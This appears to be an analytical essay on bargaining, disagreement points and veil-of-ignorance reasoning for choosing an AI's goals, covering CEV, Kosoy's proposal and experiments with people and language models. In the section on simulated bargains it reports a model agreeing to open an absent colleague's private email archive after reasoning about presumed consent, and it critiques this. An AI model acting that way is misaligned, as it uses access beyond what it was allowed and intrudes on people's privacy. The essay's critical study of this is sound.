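Mohseni uses life before AI as the baseline because the hope for mutualism is that humans will be better off for dealing with AI. Mohseni doesn't claim that this is the right standard for judging the relationship, and notes that using a standard of fair division would change the verdict on some outcomes.

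For humans, the model's "no-interaction" baseline is the status quo at a past date. Without AI, humanity might have become richer or poorer since then. If its resources had become 50% more productive, its payoff would have been 0.78, and the deal worth 0.65 would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed. If wars or disease had halved productivity instead, the payoff would have been 0.39, and even the deal worth 0.49 would be an improvement.

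The AI's baseline is a stranger one, in which it has all the world's resources and there are no humans, even though it wouldn't exist without them. Mohseni explains that the baseline concerns what the AI could produce, not how it came to exist. If the baseline were instead never having been built, almost any deal would leave the AI better off, and mutualism would depend only on whether humans gained.

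Even a deal that passes Mohseni's test may be unfair. When humans get 0.65, the AI has 74% of the resources. People might reasonably claim more than a slight improvement on their old lives, because they built the AI and it learned from what they wrote. Someone who thinks the AI's interests matter morally might reply that humans have no special right to everything they controlled before it arrived.

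## Combining many people's values in one AI

Mohseni's model mostly treats humanity as one party bargaining with an AI, but people also disagree with each other about what a powerful AI should do. Several writers have proposed setting the AI's goals through an imagined bargain among everyone it affects. A representative negotiates for each person, the representatives agree on a plan, and the AI carries it out.

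Every such proposal needs a disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to agree. A union and a firm can roughly predict what would happen if their talks failed. An imagined negotiation has no such outcome to predict, so the designer has to choose one.

### Coherent extrapolated volition and its parliament

Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) as a goal for a very advanced AI. He meant it only for builders who are confident they can give such an AI complicated goals. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that does what people now alive would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider every argument, and understood and controlled themselves better. The AI acts only where most of these wishes agree. For example, if nearly everyone would want humanity to survive but people would still prefer different pizza toppings,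 the AI would protect humanity but would not interfere with people's choice of toppings.

Leaving disputed matters alone works for choices like pizza, but less well when people want incompatible things from the same resources, because any use of those resources favors one side. For such conflicts, Arbital refers to a parliamentary model suggested by Bostrom, in which people who care strongly about one issue can use much of their influence on it. A minority that strongly wants to protect animals could then prevail over a majority that cares little either way.

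Bostrom and Ord developed the parliament for a different problem, in which one person is unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets out the rules in more detail. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that a lottery will pick the winner and that each option's chance will equal its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

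The deception gives large groups a reason to compromise. If delegates knew the real rule, 51 of 100 could ignore the other 49. Suppose two equal groups each value their own plan at 100, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 70. Each expects 50 from the lottery, so both vote for the compromise. Dale and Saad make a case for a parliamentary approach to AI alignment in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*.

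### Three disagreement points

Suppose A and B can share 100 units of benefit from an AI, and each cares only about their own share. Without the AI, A has 10 units and B has 30. If everyone dies, both have nothing. In a lottery, each has an even chance of deciding the whole split, and the winner would take all 100.

| If they don't agree | A/B | Left to gain | Nash division |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world stays without the AI | 10/30 | 60 | 40/60 |
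| Everyone dies | 0/0 | 100 | 50/50 |
| A lottery picks one person to decide | 50/50 | 0 | 50/50 |

Using the world without the AI as the baseline guarantees that the AI leaves nobody worse off, but it carries B's present advantage into the agreement. Using death as the baseline removes that advantage but guarantees very little, since a person could end up far worse off than today and still be better off than dead. The lottery baseline, also called a *random dictator*, gives everyone an equal chance of power. It produces the same division as the death baseline here only because neither A nor B cares what happens to the other.

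### Kosoy's two-stage bargain

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy started from a disagreement point (the outcome if people reach no agreement) at which everyone dies. She considered this natural if people who fail to build an aligned AI will get an unaligned one that kills them. She wanted to guarantee each person something better than survival, roughly a private utopia as isolated from the others as that person likes.

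A single bargain doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards spite. Suppose Bob's well-being is his own share minus half of Alice's. With death at zero for both, the Nash solution for 100 units maximises

*a* × (*b* − *a*/2), where *a* + *b* = 100.

Alice gets 33 units and Bob gets 67, 17 of which he gains by resenting what Alice has. Kosoy also worried that the Nash solution might leave notorious people, whom millions would like to hurt, only a little better off than dead. She preferred the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain.

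Her revised procedure separates what people want for themselves from what they want for others. It has four steps:

1. Describe each possible outcome by the lifelong experiences of every person, plus everything that nobody can observe directly.
2. Rewrite each person's preferences as if everyone else's experiences were already exactly as that person would like. Kosoy calls this "denosing", because it takes people's noses out of each other's business.
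3. Bargain over the rewritten preferences, with everyone's death as the disagreement point.
4. Work out how much each person would really value the result, and bargain again over their real preferences with that result as the new disagreement point.

In the third step, Bob imagines that Alice already has nothing, so he has no reason to push her share down, and they get 50 each. In the fourth step, Alice can refuse any deal she values less than that outcome. Bob would still like her to have less, but he now has to offer her something she wants in exchange.

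The second bargain is meant to account for people's concern about each other's lives, which they often have good reasons for but which the rewritten preferences leave out. Suppose Alice's world includes a bullfight that is worth 2 units to her, and knowing about it lowers Bob's well-being by 20. His world includes something that is worth 2 to him and lowers Alice's by 20. The first bargain leaves both in place, because each person imagines the other's world as they would like it to be. Each therefore has a share worth 50 but a real well-being of 30. In the second bargain they agree to give up both, and each person's well-being rises to 48.

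The procedure has trouble with a person who wants an experience that includes someone else's suffering, for example in a perfect simulation. That suffering is part of the person's own experiences, so the rewriting doesn't remove it. Kosoy hoped that a better mathematical account of minds would solve this, but did not claim to have one. People whom the AI creates later count only as far as people alive at the launch care about them, and Kosoy accepted that some private utopias might contain people created for the owners to dominate.

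The threat of death also gives the bargainers a reason to lie. If Alice convinces the others that any share below 60 is worse than death to her, they have to give her at least 60 or fail to agree. If Bob makes the same claim, no division of 100 units satisfies both. A milder consequence would make failure less harmful, but it would also make exaggeration less risky. Kosoy suggested giving each person an AI lawyer so that skilled negotiators would have no advantage, but another participant in the discussion pointed out that the lawyers would have the same incentive to exaggerate. Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a satisfactory answer and mentioned lie detectors and records of people's past behaviour as possible additions.

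### How a lottery can reward malice

Suppose the lottery is still the disagreement point for A and B, and B still gets 100 units of benefit from having everything, but B would slightly prefer A to suffer as well. If B wins the lottery, A ends up at minus 100. A's average over the two results is then (100 − 100)/2 = 0, while B's is still 50. An agreement can give them 50 more units in total than the lottery. The Nash solution splits this gain equally, so A gets 25 and B gets 75.

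| What A gets if B decides | Disagreement point (A/B) | Nash division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| −100 | 0/50 | 25/75 |
| −200 | −50/50 | 0/100 |

If B sincerely wants A to suffer, B receives more the more A would suffer, even if B makes no threat and doesn't intend to bargain.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) raises this objection to a parliament that represents all of humanity. He imagines a tiny group of fanatics who want everyone else punished as heretics. The invented numbers below show how the bargain works when one delegate in a hundred represents the fanatics. Each column has its own units.

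| Outcome | Value to the others | Value to the fanatics |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 0 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment | −5,000 | 50 |
| Maximum punishment | −1,000,000 | 100 |
| No deal: a 1% chance of the maximum | −10,000 | 1 |

Both sides prefer the lesser punishment to the lottery, so all hundred delegates may vote for it, and the AI would then carry it out. Without a deal, the fanatics would have lost the vote 99 to 1 and nobody would have been punished. Newberry and Ord chose plurality for the real vote to avoid the risk that an option with very little support would win. In this case, the harm comes from the delegates' false belief that the risk is real.

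Cederborg argues that the lesser punishment could be almost unlimited in severity, because a sufficiently clever AI could always devise something far worse to compare it with. That is the worst deal the others might accept, but a much milder punishment would also leave both sides better off than the lottery. The delegates' choice would depend on how they bargained, which Newberry and Ord don't fully specify. The objection is still strong, because a good procedure should not depend on the fanatics asking for little.

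Newberry and Ord distinguish their method from a random dictatorship because delegates bargain before they vote and may settle on a compromise. This fairly describes how delegates reach an agreement, but if the talks fail, each delegate votes for their own favourite outcome and expects a lottery among the favourites. The disagreement point is therefore the same as in a random dictatorship.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to Arbital in 2023. In his example, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99% agree on a heaven worth 1, their expected value under the lottery is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would be better off letting the 1% use all the world's resources in exchange for an existence worth 0. Yudkowsky called this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

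The number of people with such wishes is uncertain. One participant in the debate cited a survey in which over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Those respondents might change their minds given the knowledge and reflection that CEV assumes. But with the lottery, the share of malicious people needed to cancel the expected benefit falls as the possible harm grows. If hell were a million times as bad as heaven is good, about one in a million would be enough.

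### Suggested repairs

The simplest fix would be to tell the delegates that the majority wins. The fanatics would then have no leverage, but neither would any other minority. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) points out that majorities in ordinary politics can't suddenly oppress 49% of the population without harm or risk to themselves. A narrow majority that cares little about persecuting the rest won't start a civil war to do it. If an all-powerful AI enforced the result, those informal limits would disappear.

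Cederborg suggested a different fix in the original post. The AI would count a preference about a particular person only if that preference amounted to concern for the person's well-being, or if the person approved of it. In the 100-unit example, the AI would ignore B's wish for A to suffer. B's favourite outcome would then leave A at 0, and the division would return to 50/50.

This removes the incentive in the simplest cases, but someone has to decide what counts as concern. For example, a fanatic may sincerely believe that punishment will save a heretic's soul. The rule also protects only the people whom the AI consults. Arbital discusses the possibility that 90% of humanity, even after reflection, would want to create artificial people and own them as slaves. Those victims would not exist at the time of the bargain, so nobody could ask for their approval.

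Arbital proposes a series of checks against that possibility. The AI first works out what everyone would want, and then what the project's contributors would want, weighted by their contributions. The contributors' improved selves may accept or reject everyone's plan but can't amend it. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that, given unchecked power, would disregard everyone else. If the contributors reject that plan too, the AI shuts down and people reconsider what to do. The second attempt would probably exclude Cederborg's fanatics, but it happens only if the contributors reject the first plan.

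The researcher David Dalrymple proposed keeping the lottery but requiring the winner to choose a Pareto improvement over a world without superintelligence. If A and B would each have 10 units in that world and B won, B could take at most 90 and would have to leave A at least 10. The lottery would be worth 50 units on average to each of them, whatever B wanted to do to A. This defends effectively against malice, but it also gives every person a veto, so no plan could be chosen if somebody objected to all of them.

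### Bargaining among moral theories

The parliament was designed for one person who is uncertain among several moral theories, and the disagreement point is a problem there too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply Nash's method directly to such theories. They raise each theory's gain over the disagreement point to the power of the person's credence in that theory, multiply the results, and choose the option with the largest product. A theory with a credence of 90% therefore counts for much more than one with 10%.

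Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so no fact determines what would happen if they failed to agree. For this baseline, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider assigning each theory its worst possible result, holding a lottery among the options the theories rank highest, and doing nothing. They find no uniquely compelling choice.

An option that nobody wants can change the result. In one of their examples, Abdullah has to choose among four grant applications and is unsure whether all animals matter morally or only humans do.

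| Application | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives each theory a credence of 50% and uses its worst result as the disagreement point. Without the rat experiment, the worst results are 10 and 0. Eradicating the disease gives gains of 5 and 9, and no other option's gains have a larger product. With the rat experiment, the first theory's worst result falls to −50. Cash then gives gains of 60 and 10, for a product of 600, while eradicating the disease gives 65 and 9, for 585. Abdullah switches to cash because of an application that he would never fund. The first theory, which gives weight to rats, loses influence because its worst result is lower, just as A lost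 influence when B wished A harm. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest leaving out any option that is worse than another for one theory and no better for the other, which would exclude the rat experiment.

The weighted Nash solution can also let a very unlikely theory determine the choice. Suppose a theory with 99% credence assigns 1 to its preferred option, 0 to the other option and −200 to disagreement. A theory with 1% credence assigns 1 to its own preferred option and 0 to both the other option and disagreement. The solution maximizes the credence-weighted product of the theories' gains over disagreement, so it chooses the unlikely theory's option. That choice reduces the first theory's gain only from 201 to 200, whereas the other option would reduce the second theory's gain from 1 to 0.

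Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to choosing the option with the highest average value across the theories, weighted by credence. That method needs no disagreement point, but it requires a common scale for the theories' values, which many philosophers doubt exists. An AI that simply added up everyone's well-being would similarly need a common scale for different people's well-being, and a person whose feelings registered as very intense could dominate the total.

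### Present power as a starting point

Starting the bargain from a world without the AI means treating all present holdings as entitlements, even though they reflect past theft and luck as well as work. This disagreement point seems neutral because the designer takes nothing from anyone. In the 100-unit example, B begins with 20 units more than A and still has 20 more at the end.

B's head start matters less as the gains grow. Suppose A has 10 units today, B has 30, and the AI raises the total to 1,000. An even split of the gains would leave A with 490 and B with 510. Present power would matter much more if it also determined the weight of each person's wishes. If B's wishes counted three times as much as A's, B would take three quarters of the gains, leaving A with 250 and B with 750, the same ratio as today. A designer who worries about locking in inequality should therefore examine the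 weights at least as closely as the disagreement point, which is what each person would have without an agreement.

CEV gives each living person equal weight, partly so that people will cooperate on one AI instead of fighting over it. A commenter on Arbital argued that this aim counts against equal weights, which would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are among the people most able to obstruct the project. To prevent a conflict, the designer might have to give each of them enough to keep them from defecting. The commenter also asked what a considerate person should do after suddenly becoming dictator of the world. Dividing everything equally and leaving everything where it is would both provoke justified complaints.

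Weighting people by influence is a reasonable way to predict which agreement the powerful would accept, but it does little to justify that agreement to anyone else. A separate test is whether people would accept it without knowing their own position. Arbital's view is mixed. It includes young children and isolated tribes, who can't obstruct anything, because ignoring them would be unkind, but it leaves out animals and the dead partly because they can't protest or withdraw their support.

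"The world without the AI" may mean either the status quo or the projected baseline. If a rival would soon launch a fatal AI, the projected baseline is everyone's death, and the disagreement point that seemed to protect present holdings becomes the same as Kosoy's. Under a less drastic projection, a country that expected to win the race for AI could demand a larger share because of that expected victory.

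Future people face a similar disadvantage. Suppose 90% of people alive when the AI is launched want later generations to share in decisions, and 10% refuse to give up any power. Kosoy accepted that under her proposal the 10% would keep about a tenth of the power forever, and thought this was tolerable in exchange for their cooperation.

### People who want no AI at all

Some people would prefer a world without a powerful AI even if the AI made them rich. Suppose its supporters have 20 units today and its opponents have 60. The AI would provide 100 units to divide, but living under it would be as bad for the opponents as losing 30 units. The opponents would therefore need 90 units to be as well off as they are today, which would leave the supporters with only 10, so no division makes both groups better off than today.

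If the disagreement point is the world without the AI, the opponents keep their 60 and the AI does nothing. That respects them fully, but it also lets one person block a plan that would benefit billions. Cederborg argues that among so many people, someone almost certainly would. He imagines two people who each believe that whoever rules the world must restore an ancient Egyptian temple. They disagree about whether it should be an older temple or a newer one built from its stones, and each would rather have no AI than one that restores the wrong temple. No plan satisfies both of them, even though neither wishes anyone harm.

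A participant in that discussion suggested comparing plans with a world where the AI already exists but does nothing, so that nobody could object to its existence. Cederborg replied that a person might accept an AI that never acts but still consider any action by it illegitimate, so the veto would remain. Economists usually ignore such extreme objections when they call a policy a Pareto improvement. An AI designer could do the same, but would then have to say whose objections don't count, and each individual would lose the guarantee.

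If the disagreement point is everyone's death, and a world without AI is no longer available, the Nash solution gives the supporters 35 units and the opponents 65. Because the opponents dislike living under the AI, their 65 units are worth only 35 to them, which is 25 less than they have today. They receive compensation for this dislike but can't stop the AI. Only people who would rather see everyone dead could stop it, and Kosoy was prepared to discount the strictest of them, such as those who would accept extinction to end all suffering.

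The outcome for opponents is least predictable under the parliament. Suppose they have 49 of the 100 delegates and most want the AI to switch itself off, while the supporters most want to take all 100 units, which would leave the opponents at −30. On average, the lottery is worth about 61 to the supporters and 14 to the opponents, or 75 together. Any division of the AI's benefits is worth only 70 after the opponents' cost, so no division would leave both sides better off than the lottery, and each side votes for its own favourite. The supporters win by 51 to 49 and take everything, but if the opponents had held two more delegates, they would have switched the AI off.

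## Choosing an AI's principles behind a veil of ignorance

Suppose A has 10 units, B has 30, and both know it. If they split the gains from an AI evenly, B stays 20 units ahead. Behind a veil of ignorance, they would have to agree on a rule for the AI without knowing which of them had the 30 units. Neither could then use a larger starting share to justify a larger total, so present holdings would carry no special weight.

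John Rawls wanted the veil of ignorance to keep people from using their power to get better terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he objected to older social contract theories because people in them know their own circumstances, which lets the powerful use their "threat advantage." In John Locke's version, people start with equal political rights in a state of nature, a world without government. Rawls thought most of them could rationally give up those rights for the benefits of political society, leaving a small class of propertied white men in charge.

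Rawls also rejected using the state of nature as a no-interaction baseline. People develop their abilities, even language and reasoning, within a society, so he saw no sense in asking how much more income a person has than they would have had outside society.

### Harsanyi's average and Rawls's worst-off position

People behind the veil still need a rule for choosing. Suppose a society has three groups of equal size and two possible AI policies. The numbers measure well-being.

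| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unequal | 4 | 20 | 30 | 18 | 4 |

John Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being anyone and picks the policy with the highest expected well-being, which here equals the average. That is the unequal policy, with an average of 18 compared with 10 for the equal one. Rawls's chooser has no basis for assigning probabilities and picks the policy whose worst position is best, a rule called *maximin*. This chooser picks the equal policy, because its worst position is 10 rather than 4.

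If the numbers measured income, Harsanyi's rule might also favour the equal policy. Suppose an income of *x* gives a person well-being of 1 − 1/*x*, so that each extra unit of income adds less well-being than the last. Average well-being is then 0.90 under the equal policy and 0.89 under the unequal one. Someone who thinks poverty does enough harm can therefore prefer 10/10/10 without accepting maximin. But maximin also ranks 10/10/10 above 9/1,000/1,000, a choice Harsanyi thought no sensible person would make.

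Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so maximin requires taking the dull job, however small the risk. In his medical example, there is only one dose of an antibiotic for two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. If the worst-off take priority, the cancer patient gets the dose.

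A defender of Rawls can answer that Rawls meant his principles for a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and property laws, not for the decisions of a traveller or a doctor. People live under those institutions all their lives and can't make up for one bad outcome with many good ones. This answers the flight example, but Harsanyi also described a society that gives up the higher education of its most brilliant members to pay for a very slight improvement in one severely disabled person's condition. Rawls accepted implications of this kind. He thought that overriding the interests of the worst-off for the sake of a larger total would treat them merely as a means to other people's ends.

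Harsanyi replied that nobody is using the worst-off person; society is only declining to give them resources to which they have "no prior property rights". This reply depends on a baseline in which the resources belong to nobody yet, so it applies better to the future gains from an AI than to wealth that people already hold.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals and that neither made a technical error in decision theory. Harsanyi gives the chooser an equal chance of being anyone, which expresses an ideal of impersonality in which the chooser adds up everyone's well-being. Rawls left out probabilities to express autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. If Moehler is right, better decision theory won't settle which rule an AI should follow.

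Rawls's full theory also requires more than maximising the lowest income. As *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* sets out, everyone must first have equal basic liberties. Inequalities are then allowed only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. A policy that raised the poorest group to 12 by taking away its vote would therefore violate the first requirement. Philosophers disagree about whether private companies belong to the basic institutions that these principles cover. If they don't, the principles apply to the laws on AI but not directly to the values a company gives its model.

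### The harvesting experiments

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested what people choose for an AI when they don't know their own position. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four harvesters helped by an AI assistant. The other three were bots, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Each member had a separate field, some with far more trees than others. Participants understood that a larger harvest would earn them more money.

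Each participant chose one of two principles for the assistant. Under one, it would collect as many trees as possible by helping in the dense fields, where trees were easy to gather. Under the other, it would collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Participants in the control condition knew their field before they chose, while the others learned it only afterwards.

The next table gives the effects as odds ratios. If 40 out of 100 people would help the worst-off when they know their field, an odds ratio of 2.6 means that about 63 would do so behind the veil.

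| Study | Participants | Version | Effect on choosing to help the worst-off | Effect on keeping a choice against self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with avatars | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No clear effect |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No clear effect | No clear effect |

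The first study's large figure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6. The two large studies are more reliable, with intervals from 1.5 to 4.5 and from 1.2 to 4.0. In study 5, participants saw bar charts of the harvests but no written description of the principles. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need such descriptions to start reasoning about morality. That is plausible, but a study of this size could also have missed a moderate effect.

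When participants then explained their choices in their own words, those behind the veil mentioned fairness or equality more often in every study except the fourth, where the difference was not statistically significant. One wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." In study 1, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political views.

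These figures count against the idea that people help the worst-off only because they fear being the worst-off themselves. They also don't fit Rawls's theory well. The people he imagined behind the veil care about their own interests, and the veil makes them impartial. The participants mostly chose as he predicted, but apparently because they cared about fairness. But they gave their reasons after choosing and seeing the harvest, so some may have been justifying a choice they made on other grounds.

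Next, each participant got a new random field and said which principle they would choose for another round. The important cases were people whose principle had just helped them but would now leave them out. Of these people in study 2, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that principle, compared with 30% in the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest total, 29% kept it if they had chosen behind the veil and 33% if they had not.

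The difference between 66% and 30% probably overstates how far the veil strengthens commitment. Many people in the control group knew they had a poor field when they chose to help the worst-off, so they may have been helping themselves, with no reason to stay loyal after moving to a rich field. The second round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by staying loyal. Still, two thirds of the veil group endorsed a principle they knew would not help them, which at least suggests they saw it as more than protection against getting a poor field.

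The assistant only added trees to what people could harvest alone, so both principles improved on a world without it, and no one had to give anything up. The experiments show how people share a gain, but they don't show whether the same people would accept a principle that took trees from the rich fields.

### More options and other choosers

Weidinger and colleagues offered participants no compromise between their two principles, but earlier research suggests that many people would have chosen one if they could. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups of five students to agree on a rule for distributing income before they learned their own income class. The students could choose to maximise the lowest income (Rawls's rule), the average income (Harsanyi's rule), the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a limit on inequality. Of 34 groups, 23 chose the average with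 a guaranteed minimum. Only one group chose Rawls's rule and one chose Harsanyi's, while two chose the limit on inequality and seven failed to agree.

In the three-group example, a third policy might give 8/18/25, with an average of 17. Someone who wants the highest average with nobody below 8 would choose it, although it is neither the best for the worst-off group nor the best on average. Without that option, the same person would have to choose 10/10/10 and would look like a follower of Rawls.

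People's choices behind the veil also depend on how researchers describe it. In a 2019 study, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked people to imagine having an equal chance of being anyone affected by a dilemma, and found that this made them more willing to favour the greater good. Telling people that the chances are equal leads them towards Harsanyi's reasoning, whereas the harvesting task drew participants' attention to the disadvantaged.

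In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the student experiment with groups of language-model agents. In the main comparison, 29 of 33 AI groups chose the average with a guaranteed minimum, and three failed to agree. The students had also favoured this principle, but less consistently than the agents did.

That agreement depended on the set-up. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the lowest income, compared with 4 of 33 with American models. When the descriptions of the agents' characters were in English, 30 of 34 groups chose the guaranteed minimum. When they were in Spanish, only 17 did, and 15 reached no agreement. The models' training data may also have included accounts of the original experiment, in which case some of their agreement with the students comes from recall.

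Dong, Ma and colleagues, in *Fairness Behind the Veil*, asked four open models to choose among societies with a rich and a poor group. In the most unequal society, the rich group earned $100,000 and the poor group $10,000, while in the most equal, everyone earned $40,000. All four models avoided the most unequal society, although it had the highest average income, and phi4 always chose the most equal one. When the researchers told the models their starting position and let them migrate, the models chose the equal society only 43 times out of 782. But the equal society also no longer offered any social mobility, so knowing the starting position may not be what changed the answers.

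A model may also treat fairness differently from how the people instructing it intend. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah found that several leading models, when told to allocate resources fairly, tended to raise collective welfare instead of distributing benefits equally.

Some writers nevertheless hope that a model could choose better than a person, who can't really forget a lifetime of being rich or poor. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) points out that a language model has no class, race or inheritance of its own, yet has learned from accounts of many different lives. Neuman calls this a possible "view from everywhere". He also warns that educated and well-connected people write most of the text, and that later training may reward models for sounding fair. He proposes giving models invented groups with unfamiliar names, to test whether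 they respond to who is badly off or only to familiar labels. The differences between Chinese and American models make such tests necessary. If the choice of developer can change which principle wins, replacing human choosers with a model doesn't remove bias, because whoever picks the model can still influence the result.

### Simulated bargains

A veil of ignorance suits the choice of general principles, but an AI agent also makes many small decisions that affect people it can't consult. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that the agent approximate what those people would agree to. Contractualism is the view that the right arrangement is one the affected parties would accept under suitable conditions. "Resource-rational" means the agent puts effort into working out the agreement only when the extra accuracy is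 worth it.

The ideal is the Nash bargaining solution, with gains measured from a "non-cooperative baseline". Since finding that solution usually takes too much effort, the agent chooses among less demanding methods. It can follow an existing rule, ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way, give fixed weights to each person's welfare, or simulate a negotiation. It should pick the method whose expected mutual benefit most exceeds the effort it takes. For example, a ban on noise after 10 p.m. usually reflects what neighbours would agree to, but an agent that knew they had all consented to a New Year's Eve party could recognise an exception.

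Levine and colleagues tested part of the idea by prompting four models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They developed the prompts on 130 stories in which a stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to the property of a neighbour who is away and unreachable. In a hard case, Hank would get $1 million for replacing one flower with a plastic one. In an easy case, he would get 10 cents for pouring concrete down the drains. Another 240 stories, half of them hard, put an AI agent in a similar position. In one, the agent can save a project only by opening an absent colleague's private email archive.

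The models had to say yes or no, using one of four prompts:

| Prompt | Easy cases | Hard cases | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | Nearly perfect | Noticeably less accurate | Very short |
| Follow the obvious rules | Nearly perfect | Poor | Short |
| Simulate a bargain | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Longest |
| Choose between rules and a bargain | Nearly perfect | Between the two | Medium |

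The last prompt helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most. The results show that models can follow different methods of moral reasoning and save effort on simple cases, but they are much weaker evidence that the methods lead to good decisions. Levine and colleagues decided the correct answers themselves by asking which action would benefit everyone, and the bargaining prompt told the models to find that action. A model could therefore score highly just by applying the same definition. Many people would say that an agent should stay out of a colleague's private archive, but that answer counts as wrong on the test.

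### Where the simulated bargain starts

In the Hank stories, if Hank refuses, the stranger leaves and "everything remains as before". The disagreement point is therefore the status quo, including what everyone already owns. The prompt tells the models to ignore prior assumptions about rights, but the neighbour's consent is needed because the neighbour owns the flower.

That ownership could be worth a great deal. Suppose the neighbour would pay $10 to keep the real flower. If the swap requires the neighbour's consent, the Nash solution divides the net gain of $999,990 equally, so Hank and the neighbour each gain $499,995. If Hank had the right to change the flower without asking, he could keep the whole $1 million and the neighbour would lose $10. Behind a veil of ignorance, by contrast, neither of them would know who owned the flowerbed.

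The models' answers also leave out the neighbour's payment. A real neighbour would agree in return for a share of the money, but a model's "yes" lets Hank make the swap and keep all of it. If he keeps it all, the swap passes the compensation test without being a Pareto improvement. An agent that acts on simulated consent should therefore also arrange the payment that would have secured real consent.

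In the email story, the baseline is a forecast that, without the email, the project will be delayed by weeks and the colleague may lose a bonus and two years of job security. DeepSeek R1 refused to open the archive when it followed rules, but agreed after simulating a negotiation, because it expected the colleague to want to avoid those losses. This kind of reasoning permits more intrusion as the forecast gets worse. An agent that exaggerated the harm from a missed deadline could justify reading far more than one email.

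Changing the method can change the baseline. Levine and colleagues suggest that an agent using fixed welfare weights might count everyone equally by default. Such an agent would approve an action that gave one person 20 units and took 5 from another, because the total rises. An agent simulating a bargain would reject it unless the loser received compensation. Switching methods to save computing time could therefore change whether an agent protects people from ending up worse off than they are now.

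### Whether an imagined agreement binds anyone

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract creates no obligations, because an agreement binds only the people who actually made it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls replied that the imagined agreement is a way to work out what follows from convictions people already have, and was never meant to create new obligations. One such conviction is that nobody deserves more political rights for being born rich.

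This is a good reply to someone who shares those convictions, but someone who believes that people are entitled to whatever they acquired honestly has no reason to choose principles from behind the veil. An AI developer could use the veil to find and defend a principle, but would still need actual support from the people who have to live with it.

Dworkin's objection is stronger against simulated bargains, because these stand in for consent to a particular act. The neighbour never agreed to the plastic flower. A defender could compare the agent to a doctor who treats an unconscious patient on the assumption that the patient would agree. That doctor acts to prevent serious harm to the same patient and can explain afterwards, so the comparison supports an agent that acts in emergencies, reports what it did and compensates for any loss. It gives little support to an agent that opens private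 files whenever a deal looks profitable. Neuman makes a similar point about governments, which can't meet a duty to consult a community by using a model to predict what the community would say.

### Who is behind the veil

Suppose the society in the example buys its AI hardware from workers abroad, who would have 2 units under the equal policy and 6 under the unequal one. Once they are included, the choice is between 10/10/10/2 and 4/20/30/6. Rawls's chooser now prefers the second policy because the lowest position rises from 2 to 4, even though nothing has changed for the original three groups.

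The veil of ignorance doesn't settle whether those workers should be among the choosers. Rawls imagined an agreement among members of one society who didn't know which generation they belonged to. A broader version could hide their nationality too, and Neuman suggests that if AI agents acquired interests of their own, the choosers might also need to be unaware of whether they were human. Simulated bargains raise the same question of whom to include, on a smaller scale. In the email story, DeepSeek R1 listed the director, the colleague, the team, the company and its clients. It left out the other employees, who would also lose some privacy if agents could open archives whenever they expected the owner to agree.

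A partial answer is to place everyone the AI's principle would affect behind the veil, including the foreign workers and the other employees. That would not settle how to count people whose existence depends on the choice, and simulating the bargains would take considerably more computation.

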